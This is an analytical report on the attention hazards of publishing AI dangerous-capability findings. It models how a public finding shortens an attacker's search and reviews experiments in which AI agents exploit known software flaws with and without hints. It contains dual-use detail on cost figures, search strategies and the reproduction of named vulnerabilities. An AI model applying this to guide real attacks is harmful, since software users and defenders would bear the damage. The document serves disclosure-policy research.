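# Attention hazards from publishing dangerous AI capability findings that outsiders could rediscover

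## What an attention hazard is, and what a capability report contains

An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing attention to a harmful possibility, even when the facts behind it are already available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2011 in a catalogue of ways true information can do harm. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities now use the term because they have to decide how much of what they find to publish.

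Suppose testers discover that a publicly sold model gives real help with breaking into computer networks. Publishing this can do harm even though anyone with an account could have discovered it by trying the model. Without the report, an attacker would have to think of looking, and to pick this model and this task from a great many others.

### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition excludes false information because its dangers are obvious, as with a carcinogenic drug that everyone believes to be safe. The paper then classifies these hazards by what is communicated. A data hazard comes from spreading specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes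 from spreading a general idea, which can be dangerous even without details because a well-prepared reader can work those out. An attention hazard comes from the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data", even when the ideas and data are already known.

Bostrom's examples show the difference between idea hazards and attention hazards, which are easy to confuse. The thought of making a bomb from a fission reaction is an idea hazard because it may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, if he has not already had it. Viral weapons illustrate an attention hazard. Everyone already knows that viruses kill people, but if a country's officials talk constantly about defending against viral attack, an adversary may infer, without learning any biology, that viruses are a more promising field for him than explosives or chemical weapons.

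Bostrom takes the attention hazard seriously because an adversary "faces a vast search task". An attacker could do harm in countless ways, but most are poorly suited to his aims, and he has to find the ones that suit. Anyone who names a few especially potent ones does part of the search for him. So the better defenders become at identifying their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy who reads them.

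Bostrom argued that discussing an idea can be hazardous even if it is already public, because each further discussion can make it more salient. An idea may be in print somewhere, yet a particular attacker may never have come across it, or may have read it once and moved on. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. All of this is conceptual argument. Bostrom gave examples rather than measurements, and he set aside how common or serious such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. He shows that an attention hazard can exist, but not how large it is in any real case.

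### How evaluators test a model

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give real help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished it from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities to cause harm. They expected these evaluations to be run by developers, outside researchers with access from the developer, and independent auditors. Government institutes now run them as well. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) describe dangerous capability evaluations as a key component of companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

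Evaluation methods vary. In a benchmark, evaluators give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and count its successes. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model, much as an attacker would. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step laboratory work.

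Carrying out a protocol takes more than writing it. Musheno compares the harmful outcome to a gate of a certain height. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder, built from money, skill, materials and access, and the model may add rungs. A useful evaluation measures how much closer the model brings a specified actor to a specified harmful outcome, which can't be inferred from a high score alone.

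### What the report states

Developers and government institutes publish the results in documents called model reports, model cards or system cards. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much and too little caution, and gives outsiders time to prepare safeguards.

A typical report names the model and the domain, describes the method, gives scores and ends with a judgement of risk. Two examples from 2026 are the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

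| | AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Domain | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological weapons (biological tests shown) |
| Method | Hacking puzzles, and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network | Red-teaming by experts, a tabletop exercise, automated tests |
| Scores | 73% success on expert-level puzzles; 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks (threshold 0.80); 0.58 on a virology test on which experts average 0.221 |
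| Judgement | Can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access | Could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known weapon; cannot replace the rare experts whom a novel one requires |

Both reports also state the limits of their findings. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty". Its reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors in the model's advice, and dose figures that turned out to be guesses.

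Reports give much less detail on how the evaluators obtained their results. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. These were among the most detailed reports of their time. Together they met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but a report generally met far fewer for any one test. None gave an example question from its benchmarks or the full procedure for eliciting the model's best performance. Readers of the Claude Opus 4 report could learn that one private test had 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of weaponisation, but not whether it required recalling facts or planning.

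A report of this sort consists largely of pointers, which tell readers where to look but not what to do there. The missing detail is not good evidence of a policy of caution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes many of these evaluations as very opaque and suggests only that this is "perhaps" to reduce such hazards. McCaslin and colleagues mention a more ordinary pressure, that companies write their reports in a hurry to meet commercial schedules.

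### Findings that others could rediscover

A finding is rediscoverable if someone outside the evaluating team could reach it with the access and tools they have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes an example. A recent system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and people discovered this only after its release. Anyone with access to the system could have tried the same thing.

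Outsiders often cannot rediscover findings about models they cannot use. Anthropic, for example, gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and took several of the model's biology scores from an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards. Access to the model may not be enough either. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a highly detailed report may not let others replicate every result, since the evaluators may have used private test questions or private scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and steps to follow). A security firm with good software of its own may therefore be able to rediscover a finding that somebody with only a chat window could not.

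Rediscoverable findings fit Bostrom's definition of an attention hazard a little loosely. He was writing about ideas and data that are already known and in the open literature, whereas a rediscoverable finding may be known only to the evaluators, though others have the means to find it. How much a report gives away then depends on how much work it would take to find the same thing independently. If it would take ten minutes with the model, the report adds little except a direction to look in, and the hazard is almost purely one of attention. If it would take months of skilled work, a detailed enough report can also spare readers that work, and it begins to resemble a data hazard. Most real findings probably fall somewhere in between, which is one reason "they could have found it anyway" is a weaker defence of publication than it sounds.

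Findings can also be about a model or about the world. The AI Security Institute's result on the simulated network is about a model, as is a finding that a model gives real help with a certain task. A finding that a certain program has a flaw is about the world. The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, produced findings of this second kind. According to CSIS, the systems in it found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches.

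Anyone can find a flaw in a program, with a different model or with none, and the flaw loses its value to attackers as the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. An outsider can discover what a model can do only by using that model or a similar one, but may then be able to use the capability against many targets. Someone who reads a report of the capability learns which model to use and can choose the target. The developer can respond by adding safeguards or restricting access, unless the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw or correct the copies already in circulation. Some reports contain both kinds of finding, as when evaluators name a model and the flaws it found.

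### How evaluators came to recognise the hazard

In 2023, when tests for dangerous capabilities were new, Shevlane and colleagues devoted a section to the hazards of conducting and reporting them. The first hazard they listed was that evaluators might spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. Test datasets could help others train models for the same tasks. Elicitation techniques, meaning the prompting and extra training that bring out what a model can do, could help a bad actor do the same with a similar model. Results that demonstrated a novel offensive technology could spur investment in weapons programmes or cyber-offence. On this point they recalled a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

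In Bostrom's terms, the bomb is an idea hazard. Its lesson concerns people who learn for the first time that something can be done, and it gives little guidance on abilities that any paying user could observe.

Two years later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, named the other hazard explicitly. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns that reports may increase the risks they study by "raising awareness about how AI might be misused", and it sorts the contents of a report into tiers according to who should see them. Its advice on naming models bears directly on rediscoverable findings. The Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models, but says they may name a model that is already publicly available, since outside security experts can then help to fix the problem. It conceded that naming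 the model may increase the hazard. An attacker can start using a publicly available model the same day a report names it.

McCaslin and colleagues treat "information/attention hazards" as a single item. Their examples of hazardous information are all details, such as how to acquire a weapon or little-known facts about specific pathogens. Their proposed remedy suits that kind of hazard. The developer leaves the sensitive details out of the report, shows them to an independent body such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. This does less about attention, because a headline finding that a named model performs above expert level in virology directs attackers to that model and field even with every detail removed. Under their standard, each report should also describe the type of attacker, the means of attack and the ability that would make it possible. Together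 these amount to a misuse route, a particular way of using a model to cause harm. Readers need this information to judge whether a test is relevant, but it is also what an attacker is looking for.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting evaluations, includes an entry where evaluators explain how they weigh transparency against misuse when deciding what to disclose. Another entry covers the opposite danger, that evaluations go unreported. The field accepts that the hazard exists but has not settled how large it is. The Frontier Model Forum based its tiers on expert discussions and expects that its guidelines may change as others study information and attention hazards further.

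## How a public finding shortens an attacker's search

Bostrom's point that an adversary faces a vast search task suggests that we can estimate a report's value to an attacker by how much searching it saves him. A simple model of search can illustrate this. Its numbers are rounded for easy arithmetic, except for the costs that Anthropic published for a real search, and the model is better at showing which quantities matter than how large they are.

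### The order of search

An attacker might have N possible misuse routes. A route might be one model paired with one task, so 20 models and 50 tasks make 1,000 routes. If he is looking for software flaws, a route might be one source code file. Each route has some probability *p* of working and takes some amount *c* of money or time to test. He tests them one by one and stops at the first that works.

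The cheapest approach is to work down the list from highest to lowest *p* divided by *c*, the chance of success per dollar. Lidbetter's *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (2025) traces this result to a 1957 exercise by the mathematician Richard Bellman and to an equivalent 1956 rule for scheduling jobs. Geiger and Barnett give a short proof in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, using an example that Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane devised in 1975, in which a man digs for treasure at several sites and wants to find any one chest as cheaply as possible.

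Suppose sites A and B are next to each other in his plan. If he digs at A first, he pays A's cost, plus B's cost if A is empty, so his expected cost is *c*(A) + (1 − *p*(A)) × *c*(B). If he digs at B first, it is *c*(B) + (1 − *p*(B)) × *c*(A). Subtracting one from the other shows that starting with A is cheaper exactly when A has the higher *p*/*c*. Any plan that doesn't go from highest *p*/*c* to lowest has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and he saves money by swapping them.

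The rule can put a less likely route ahead of a more likely one. Suppose A works with probability 10% and costs $1,000 to test, while B works with probability 2% and costs $100. B should come first because the expected total cost is then $1,080, compared with $1,090 if A comes first.

Real attackers seem to reason in roughly this way. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) reports that hackers often discard strategies they think would take extreme effort, even potentially very effective ones, in favour of easier approaches. They also build new tools only when they can't adapt existing ones. Anthropic's researchers searched in a similar order when they used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model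 first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, and the search started with the most promising files. They ranked by likelihood alone, which gives the same order as *p*/*c* if the files take about the same effort to search.

Publishing a finding makes an attacker think the route it names is more likely to work. He may also find the route easier to test, because the report describes roughly what to try. A route that was 700th on his list can then move to the top.

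### What a pointer saves

Suppose every test takes the same effort, exactly one of the N routes works, and the attacker has no idea which. The working route is equally likely to be anywhere in the order he tries them, so he expects to make (N + 1)/2 tests. With 100 routes, a pointer to the right one cuts the expected number of tests from 50.5 to one.

A finding that gives only part of the answer can shorten the search nearly as much. With all 1,000 pairs of models and tasks to search, the attacker expects to need 500.5 tests. If he learns which model to use but not which task, he has 50 pairs left and expects to need 25.5 tests, about 95% fewer.

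The saving is much smaller when working routes are common. If K of the N routes work and any one of them is enough, the expected number of tests is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With 100 routes, that is about ten tests if nine work and about two if 50 work, so in the second case a pointer saves very little.

An attacker may also try the right model on the right task and get nothing useful because he worded the request badly. Suppose a test of the working route succeeds with probability *q*. When one of N routes works, Lidbetter gives the expected number of tests as N/*q* − (N − 1)/2. With 100 routes and *q* of one half, that is 150.5 tests. An attacker who knows the route needs two on average, so the pointer cuts the work by a factor of about 75, compared with about 50 if tests never missed. The factor is larger because an attacker without a pointer who fails on the right route does not know it was the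 right one, and under the optimal plan he tries the other 99 before returning to it.

An attacker who was going to search anyway gains a head start, which is the time publication saves him in reaching the finding. In the simplest case, a pointer saves him about seven weeks at one test a day.

### Deciding whether to search at all

Many people who might do harm never start looking for a way to do it. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) studies a searcher who must pay a fee to find out what each of several uncertain opportunities holds. His solution gives each opportunity a "reservation price", which determines the order of search and when to stop. If there is a single route that yields either a prize or nothing, testing it is worthwhile only if the believed chance of success, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the expected cost.

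Suppose there are 100 routes, at most one of which works, and that each test costs $100 and never misses a working route. Before any report appears, the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the routes works. If one does, he will need 50.5 tests on average, costing $5,050. If none does, he will spend $10,000 on all 100 tests before he finds out. His expected cost is therefore $9,010. Since he has only a 20% chance of success, the search is worthwhile only if success is worth more than $45,050 to him.

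A report can change what he believes in two ways. It can persuade him that a working route exists, and it can show him which one it is. Working these out separately gives the following:

| What the attacker believes | Expected cost | Smallest prize that justifies the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that some route works, no idea which | $9,010 | $45,050 |
| 90% chance that some route works, no idea which | $5,545 | about $6,160 |
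| 20% chance that one particular route works | $100 | $500 |
| 90% chance that one particular route works | $100 | about $110 |

Attackers who value success at more than $45,050 would have searched without the report, so it only gives them a head start. Those who value it at between about $110 and $45,050 would search only because of the report. The claim that "they could have found it anyway" is most misleading about this second group. They could have bought access and run the tests, but they would not have, because the search looked like a waste of money.

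The two middle rows correspond loosely to Bostrom's idea hazard and attention hazard. Announcing that some unnamed model gives real help with an attack reveals that such help is possible, which lowers the smallest worthwhile prize from $45,050 to about $6,160. Singling out one route, with no new evidence that it works, lowers the figure to $500. In this example, knowing where to look helps the attacker more than knowing that there is something to find. The reverse would be true if there were only three or four routes to try, or if the attacker started out nearly certain that nothing works.

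Research on cybercrime supports the idea that start-up costs hold attackers back. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, dispute the common assumption that attackers will exploit every vulnerability. In their model, which they compare with evidence from two million attack signatures, the large fixed cost of developing an exploit (the code or procedure that turns a flaw into an attack) leads attackers to delay. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a toy model in which the attacker pays up front to find a flaw and build the exploit. Because that cost is large, an attack has to reach many victims to pay for itself. Attacking a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so small programs make poor targets. If so, anything that cuts the up-front cost, including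 a pointer to where to look, would bring smaller targets within range.

A published flaw may also become less valuable to attackers as users install the fix. Carlini and colleagues relied on this when they published detailed walkthroughs of two exploits for Linux, the widely used operating system. Maintainers had fixed the underlying flaws more than a year earlier, and the team judged that publication added no risk. But users have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw, and the fix can help attackers find it. They call a patch a "roadmap to the bug", since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

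### Persisting after a failure

Once he has started, an attacker who has read a report behaves differently from one who has not, because he learns less from a failed attempt. In this example, tests again miss half the time and still cost $100 each, and success is worth $10,000 to him.

An attacker acting on a hunch might give a route a 5% chance of working. His first test has a 2.5% chance of success, which is worth $250 to him, so he runs it. If it fails, either the route is useless or it works and he was unlucky, and by Bayes' rule the chance that it works falls to about 2.6%. A second test is still worth $128, so he tries again. If that fails too, a third is worth only $65, and he gives up.

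An attacker who has read a credible report starts out 90% confident that the route works. After three failures he still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the route works, and by the same arithmetic he keeps going until his ninth failure. He is as rational and skilled as an attacker who hasn't read the report. The only difference is that he has reason to blame his own technique rather than the route.

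The treasure-digging example gives another reason to persist. Simon and Kadane's digger removes earth in slices and can reach a deep slice only after clearing the ones above it. As Geiger and Barnett point out, always digging wherever the next slice looks best is then a mistake, because a poor slice can be worth removing for what lies under it. Suppose the top slice at one site costs $100 to remove and certainly holds nothing, while the slice beneath costs another $100 and has a 50% chance of holding treasure. Together they offer a 50% chance for $200. That beats a second site with a 10% chance for $100, but a digger who looks only at the top slices will never choose the first site.

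An attacker's first attempts to get help from a model can fail. The model refuses or answers vaguely, and gives useful help only after more work. An attacker who doesn't know that such help is obtainable has little reason to continue. A report that evaluators eventually got real help gives him a reason, even if it omits everything about how they did it.

### The cost of one flaw in OpenBSD

Anthropic's April 2026 account provides real prices, which are rarely available, to use in the model. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in internet equipment such as firewalls.

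Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started an AI agent there, and prompted it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. Each agent focused on a different file so that the runs would not keep finding the same bug. Another agent then checked whether each reported bug was real and interesting. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

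An attacker who reads the report learns where the flaw is without searching for it. Suppose he needs this particular flaw, perhaps because his target runs OpenBSD and he wants to knock it offline. The report cuts his cost from about $20,000 for the whole search to about $50 for a single run, a factor of about 400. The factor is below 1,000, the number of runs in the search, because the successful run may have cost two and a half times the average of about $20. Both prices are upper limits, so the factor is approximate.

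The ratio also depends on when the searcher stops. If exactly one of a thousand runs would find the flaw, and he could recognise it and stop at once, he would need about 500 runs on average. These would cost around $10,000, and the ratio would fall to 200. If each run instead has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, he should expect to need a thousand runs, and the ratio is 400 again. It is also 400 for someone who wants the most serious flaw in the program, because he has to see all the flaws to know which one that is.

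The ratio is smaller for an attacker who will accept any flaw, because the thousand runs also produced "several dozen" other findings. If that means 36, the $20,000 comes to about $555 per finding, or about 11 times the cost of the $50 run. The ratio would be about 17 with 24 findings and about 7 with 60.

The two ratios differ because the attackers are looking for different things. An attacker who needs one particular flaw has no use for the other results, so the full cost of the search goes toward a single discovery. An attacker who will take any flaw can use most of those results, so his search was never very long. The formula for K working routes gives nearly the same answer. With 36 useful runs among 1,000, he expects to need about 27 runs, or $540. A real attacker probably falls between the two, because the 27-year-old flaw was the most critical one the search found in OpenBSD, and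 some of the others may have been of little use to him.

Both ratios also leave out the cost of the work that follows discovery, which a pointer doesn't reduce. Carlini and colleagues report this cost for the two Linux flaws, which were already public. One exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day to build, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. These were different flaws in a different system, and crashing a machine may take less work than seizing control of it. Still, suppose an attacker had to spend another $1,000 after finding a flaw. If he needed that particular flaw, a pointer would cut his total from $21,000 to $1,050, a factor of 20. If any flaw would do, the pointer would cut his total from $1,555 to $1,050, a factor of about 1.5.

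The $50 figure is also weak because it is the price of a successful run, and a second run on the same file might fail. If only one run in ten would find the flaw again, a reader of the report should expect to pay $500, and the ratio falls from 400 to 40. Outsiders' attempts to reproduce the published flaws are a better guide to that chance than one successful run. The outsiders also had to use other models, since Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

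### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every attacker has the same costs and chances of success, but in practice these depend on skill. It also assumes that the attacker can tell whether a test has succeeded, which is fair for many software flaws. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an automatic tool can check whether such errors are real. When they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all of them were real. A novice who asks an AI model for advice on growing a virus has no such tool. He might well miss errors like those that Anthropic's reviewers found in the biological advice of Mythos 5.1, so even if a published finding led him to the right model, he could get a wrong answer and not know it.

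An attacker's skill may matter less as models improve. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The report doesn't include how often such attempts failed, so it shows that this is possible but not how likely a typical beginner is to succeed.

An attacker who has found a route may still need materials and face other obstacles before causing harm. In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences prevented it from turning any of them into a remote attack. If a biological weapons project still needs $500,000 for equipment and supplies, saving $20,000 on the search reduces the total by about 4%. A public finding probably helps attackers most where searching is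 the main expense, as it often is in software.

The fear of being caught is harder to price. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) includes it in a formula for the attacker's costs. The formula multiplies the cost of developing the exploit by a factor that rises with the importance of the target, and adds the result to the total, so an exploit that is cheaper to develop also counts as less risky to use. That is partly right, since an attacker who probes less leaves fewer traces. But the prison sentence is the same however easily the flaw was found, and anyone it deters will probably still be deterred after reading the report. The table of prizes therefore overstates how many new attackers result from publication, perhaps by a lot.

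A report may point to a route that doesn't work, either because evaluators overrated the model or because the developer has since added safeguards. When tests are reliable, this barely lengthens the attacker's search. He tries the named route, then expects 50 more tests among the remaining 99, for a total of 51 instead of 50.5. A report that is right only half the time still cuts his expected search from 50.5 tests to 26. When a test can fail even on a working route, however, a credible report encourages him to keep retrying the route it names. If that route doesn't work and he allows himself nine failures, he will waste all nine on it.

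*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models how much attackers and defenders should spend, and finds that the amounts depend heavily on estimates of the attacker's gains and the victim's losses. It notes that either side could therefore profit by spreading false estimates. An evaluator who deliberately spread false estimates would also mislead the governments and security teams that rely on honest reports.

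## How much it helps an AI system to be told where to look

Attackers don't publish their failed searches, so it is hard to measure how much being told where to look helps them. The effect is easier to measure in an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. Researchers give the agent a program with a known flaw and compare how often it succeeds with and without a hint. Nearly all of these experiments involve software, where a test can usually show whether an attack worked.

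### Known flaws, with and without the public description

Most publicly known software flaws have an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. An entry names the affected program and describes the problem in a few sentences. Many entries contain no instructions for an attack, so they do little more than show a reader where to look.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 real flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable software in an isolated environment and gave the agent a browser, a terminal and five attempts at each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without it. The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of the five attempts worked, and a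 single attempt worked 40% of the time.

Failure to find the flaws explains only part of why GPT-4 did worse without the description. It still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases. If the description only gave the location, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of those five, but it exploited one. Fang and colleagues suspect that the agent ran out of room in its context window (the amount of text a model can work with at once). Another possibility is that the description also helps by confirming that the flaw is real, and without it the agent had no reason to concentrate on its correct guess.

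The description did nothing for weaker models. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the 15 flaws even when they had it.

A run with GPT-4 cost $3.52 on average, so five attempts at each of the 15 flaws cost about $264. With the descriptions, the agent exploited 13 flaws, at about $20 each. Without them it exploited one, at about $264 if the runs cost about the same. This 13-fold difference is probably an underestimate, because the agent stopped after five attempts at each of the 14 flaws it failed to exploit, and some of those might have taken hundreds.

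A year later, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap. It tested three agents, all built on a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, on 40 critical flaws in web applications. Within five attempts, the highest success rate was 25% with a description of the flaw and 13% without one.

The difference in scoring may explain much of this. Fang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent exploited the flaw being tested. Zhu and colleagues counted any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or copying a secret table, whichever flaw the agent used. A pointer to one flaw therefore mattered less.

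One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without descriptions, it sometimes exploited easier flaws than the ones they named. In one payroll application, it broke in through the login form, while the description named a flaw on an inner page. A description can therefore hinder a searcher if it directs them away from an easier route.

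The descriptions did not make attempts cheaper either. The agents spent the same or slightly more when given a description, perhaps because they investigated further, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. An attacker who trusts a report might likewise keep trying after failures that would have led him to abandon a hunch.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old, but *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own models, provides evidence on 2026 models. The models were given the patch itself, which is a stronger pointer than a CVE entry. For each of 18 Firefox patches, each model had three attempts to crash the old version of the browser without crashing the repaired one. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview then turned eight of its crashes into working exploits, and Opus 4.8 turned two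 of its crashes into exploits.

Xiao and colleagues ran no trials without the patch, so their study can't show how much of the success was due to it. It does show that the same pointer helps some models much more than others. A weak model can't use it. A model strong enough to find the flaw unaided would presumably gain less than one that needs help, apart from saving time and money, but testing this would require running the same strong model with and without the pointer.

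The study also gives a sense of how long such a pointer stays useful. Mozilla publishes Firefox repairs in its source code before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and its first working exploit in just under an hour. Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its publicly sold models for these tests, so those models might have refused the same requests from an ordinary customer.

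### The flaws that Anthropic described

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partner organisations got access at first and that the company extended the programme to about 150 more in June. Carlini and colleagues say the restriction was meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models become widely available.

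Outsiders could not use the model, but they could read about a few of the flaws it had found, mostly ones that maintainers had already fixed. The two that became test cases were the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker take complete control of a machine that shares files over a network.

FreeBSD had already disclosed its flaw in an advisory on March 26, according to AISLE, a company that builds AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws. Anthropic's announcement twelve days later mainly added attention and a much fuller account. Within two days of the announcement, AISLE had tested cheap models on both flaws, and within ten days another security company, Semgrep, had done the same with five models it chose itself. They picked these two functions, out of the millions of lines in two operating systems,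 because Anthropic had written about them. Both companies were defenders and vendors rather than attackers, but their interest shifted as one would expect from Bostrom's definition.

The companies ran these tests to find out whether Mythos Preview had done something other models could not. The tests also indicate how much of the discovery work remained for someone who already knew where to look.

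### One function at a time

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes the tests at AISLE, which he founded. His team took the flawed function from each operating system and gave it to eight small or cheap models, along with some explanation of how it fitted into the rest of the system. Each model had to answer in a single reply, without using tools or running code. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short chunk of text).

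Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the full chain of errors in the OpenBSD flaw. Fort's summary table also has a tick for the Chinese model Kimi K2, but his detailed table lists its reconstruction as partial. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. The FreeBSD flaw is a common mistake that a reader who knows the type can see in the code, whereas the OpenBSD flaw appears only when several conditions coincide, each of them harmless or seemingly impossible.

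Some prompts in Fort's tests contained hints about what to consider, so he treats the scores as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. He did not test whether the models could carry out an attack, but he did ask how they would get round one practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome on FreeBSD. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution, but several proposed others, which his team did not test.

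Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argues that AISLE's prompts revealed far too much, because they described how the flaw works and a model given such a description will find the flaw reliably. Semgrep therefore removed the hints and simply asked the models to find the vulnerability. It ran five models eight times each on both flaws, first with the whole source file and then with only the flawed function.

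The table below counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model gave the right function as its main finding and explained a good part of the flaw, meaning at least two of its three elements for OpenBSD and at least part of the mechanism for FreeBSD.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
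| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| All runs (of 40) | 1 | 29 | 2 | 25 |

Across both flaws, the models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and in 54 of 80 when given only the function. These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run lists, which differ in places from its text. In the text, DeepSeek has five misses and three empty responses on the FreeBSD function, but those are its results for the whole file. The list for the function records three partial explanations. Gemini's zero on the FreeBSD function is a little harsh, since it named the right function in all eight runs but didn't describe the mechanism.

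Semgrep's main finding is that none of the models found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That is fair if finding a flaw means explaining it completely and reliably. No run earned full marks on FreeBSD. On OpenBSD, only four runs gave all three elements of the explanation, and one of those four still concluded that the code was safe. But an attacker may not need a complete explanation. A partial one that identifies the right location gives him something to test, and Opus 4.6 produced one in all 16 of its runs on isolated functions. Given the whole FreeBSD file, it still reached the right function in seven of eight runs, though only after first reporting a different bug, but it missed the flaw in every run on the whole OpenBSD file.

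Even Semgrep's whole-file test told the model where to look. Its prompt asked for "the vulnerability in this file", which revealed that there was one, and somebody had already picked the file from the roughly 35,000 in the FreeBSD kernel. Neither company compared a model that was told which file to search with one that was told only the operating system. For most attackers starting from nothing, finding the right file would be the longer part of the search.

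### Software that narrows the search

Someone who hasn't been told which function is flawed can have software work through the file piece by piece. The security company Vidoc did this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both publicly available. In its test, described in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent then examined each piece and could check its suspicions against other files. The flawed FreeBSD function was piece 30 of 42.

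With this arrangement, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it each time. Opus 4.6 had missed that flaw all eight times in Semgrep's whole-file test. Both models had only partial success on two further flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

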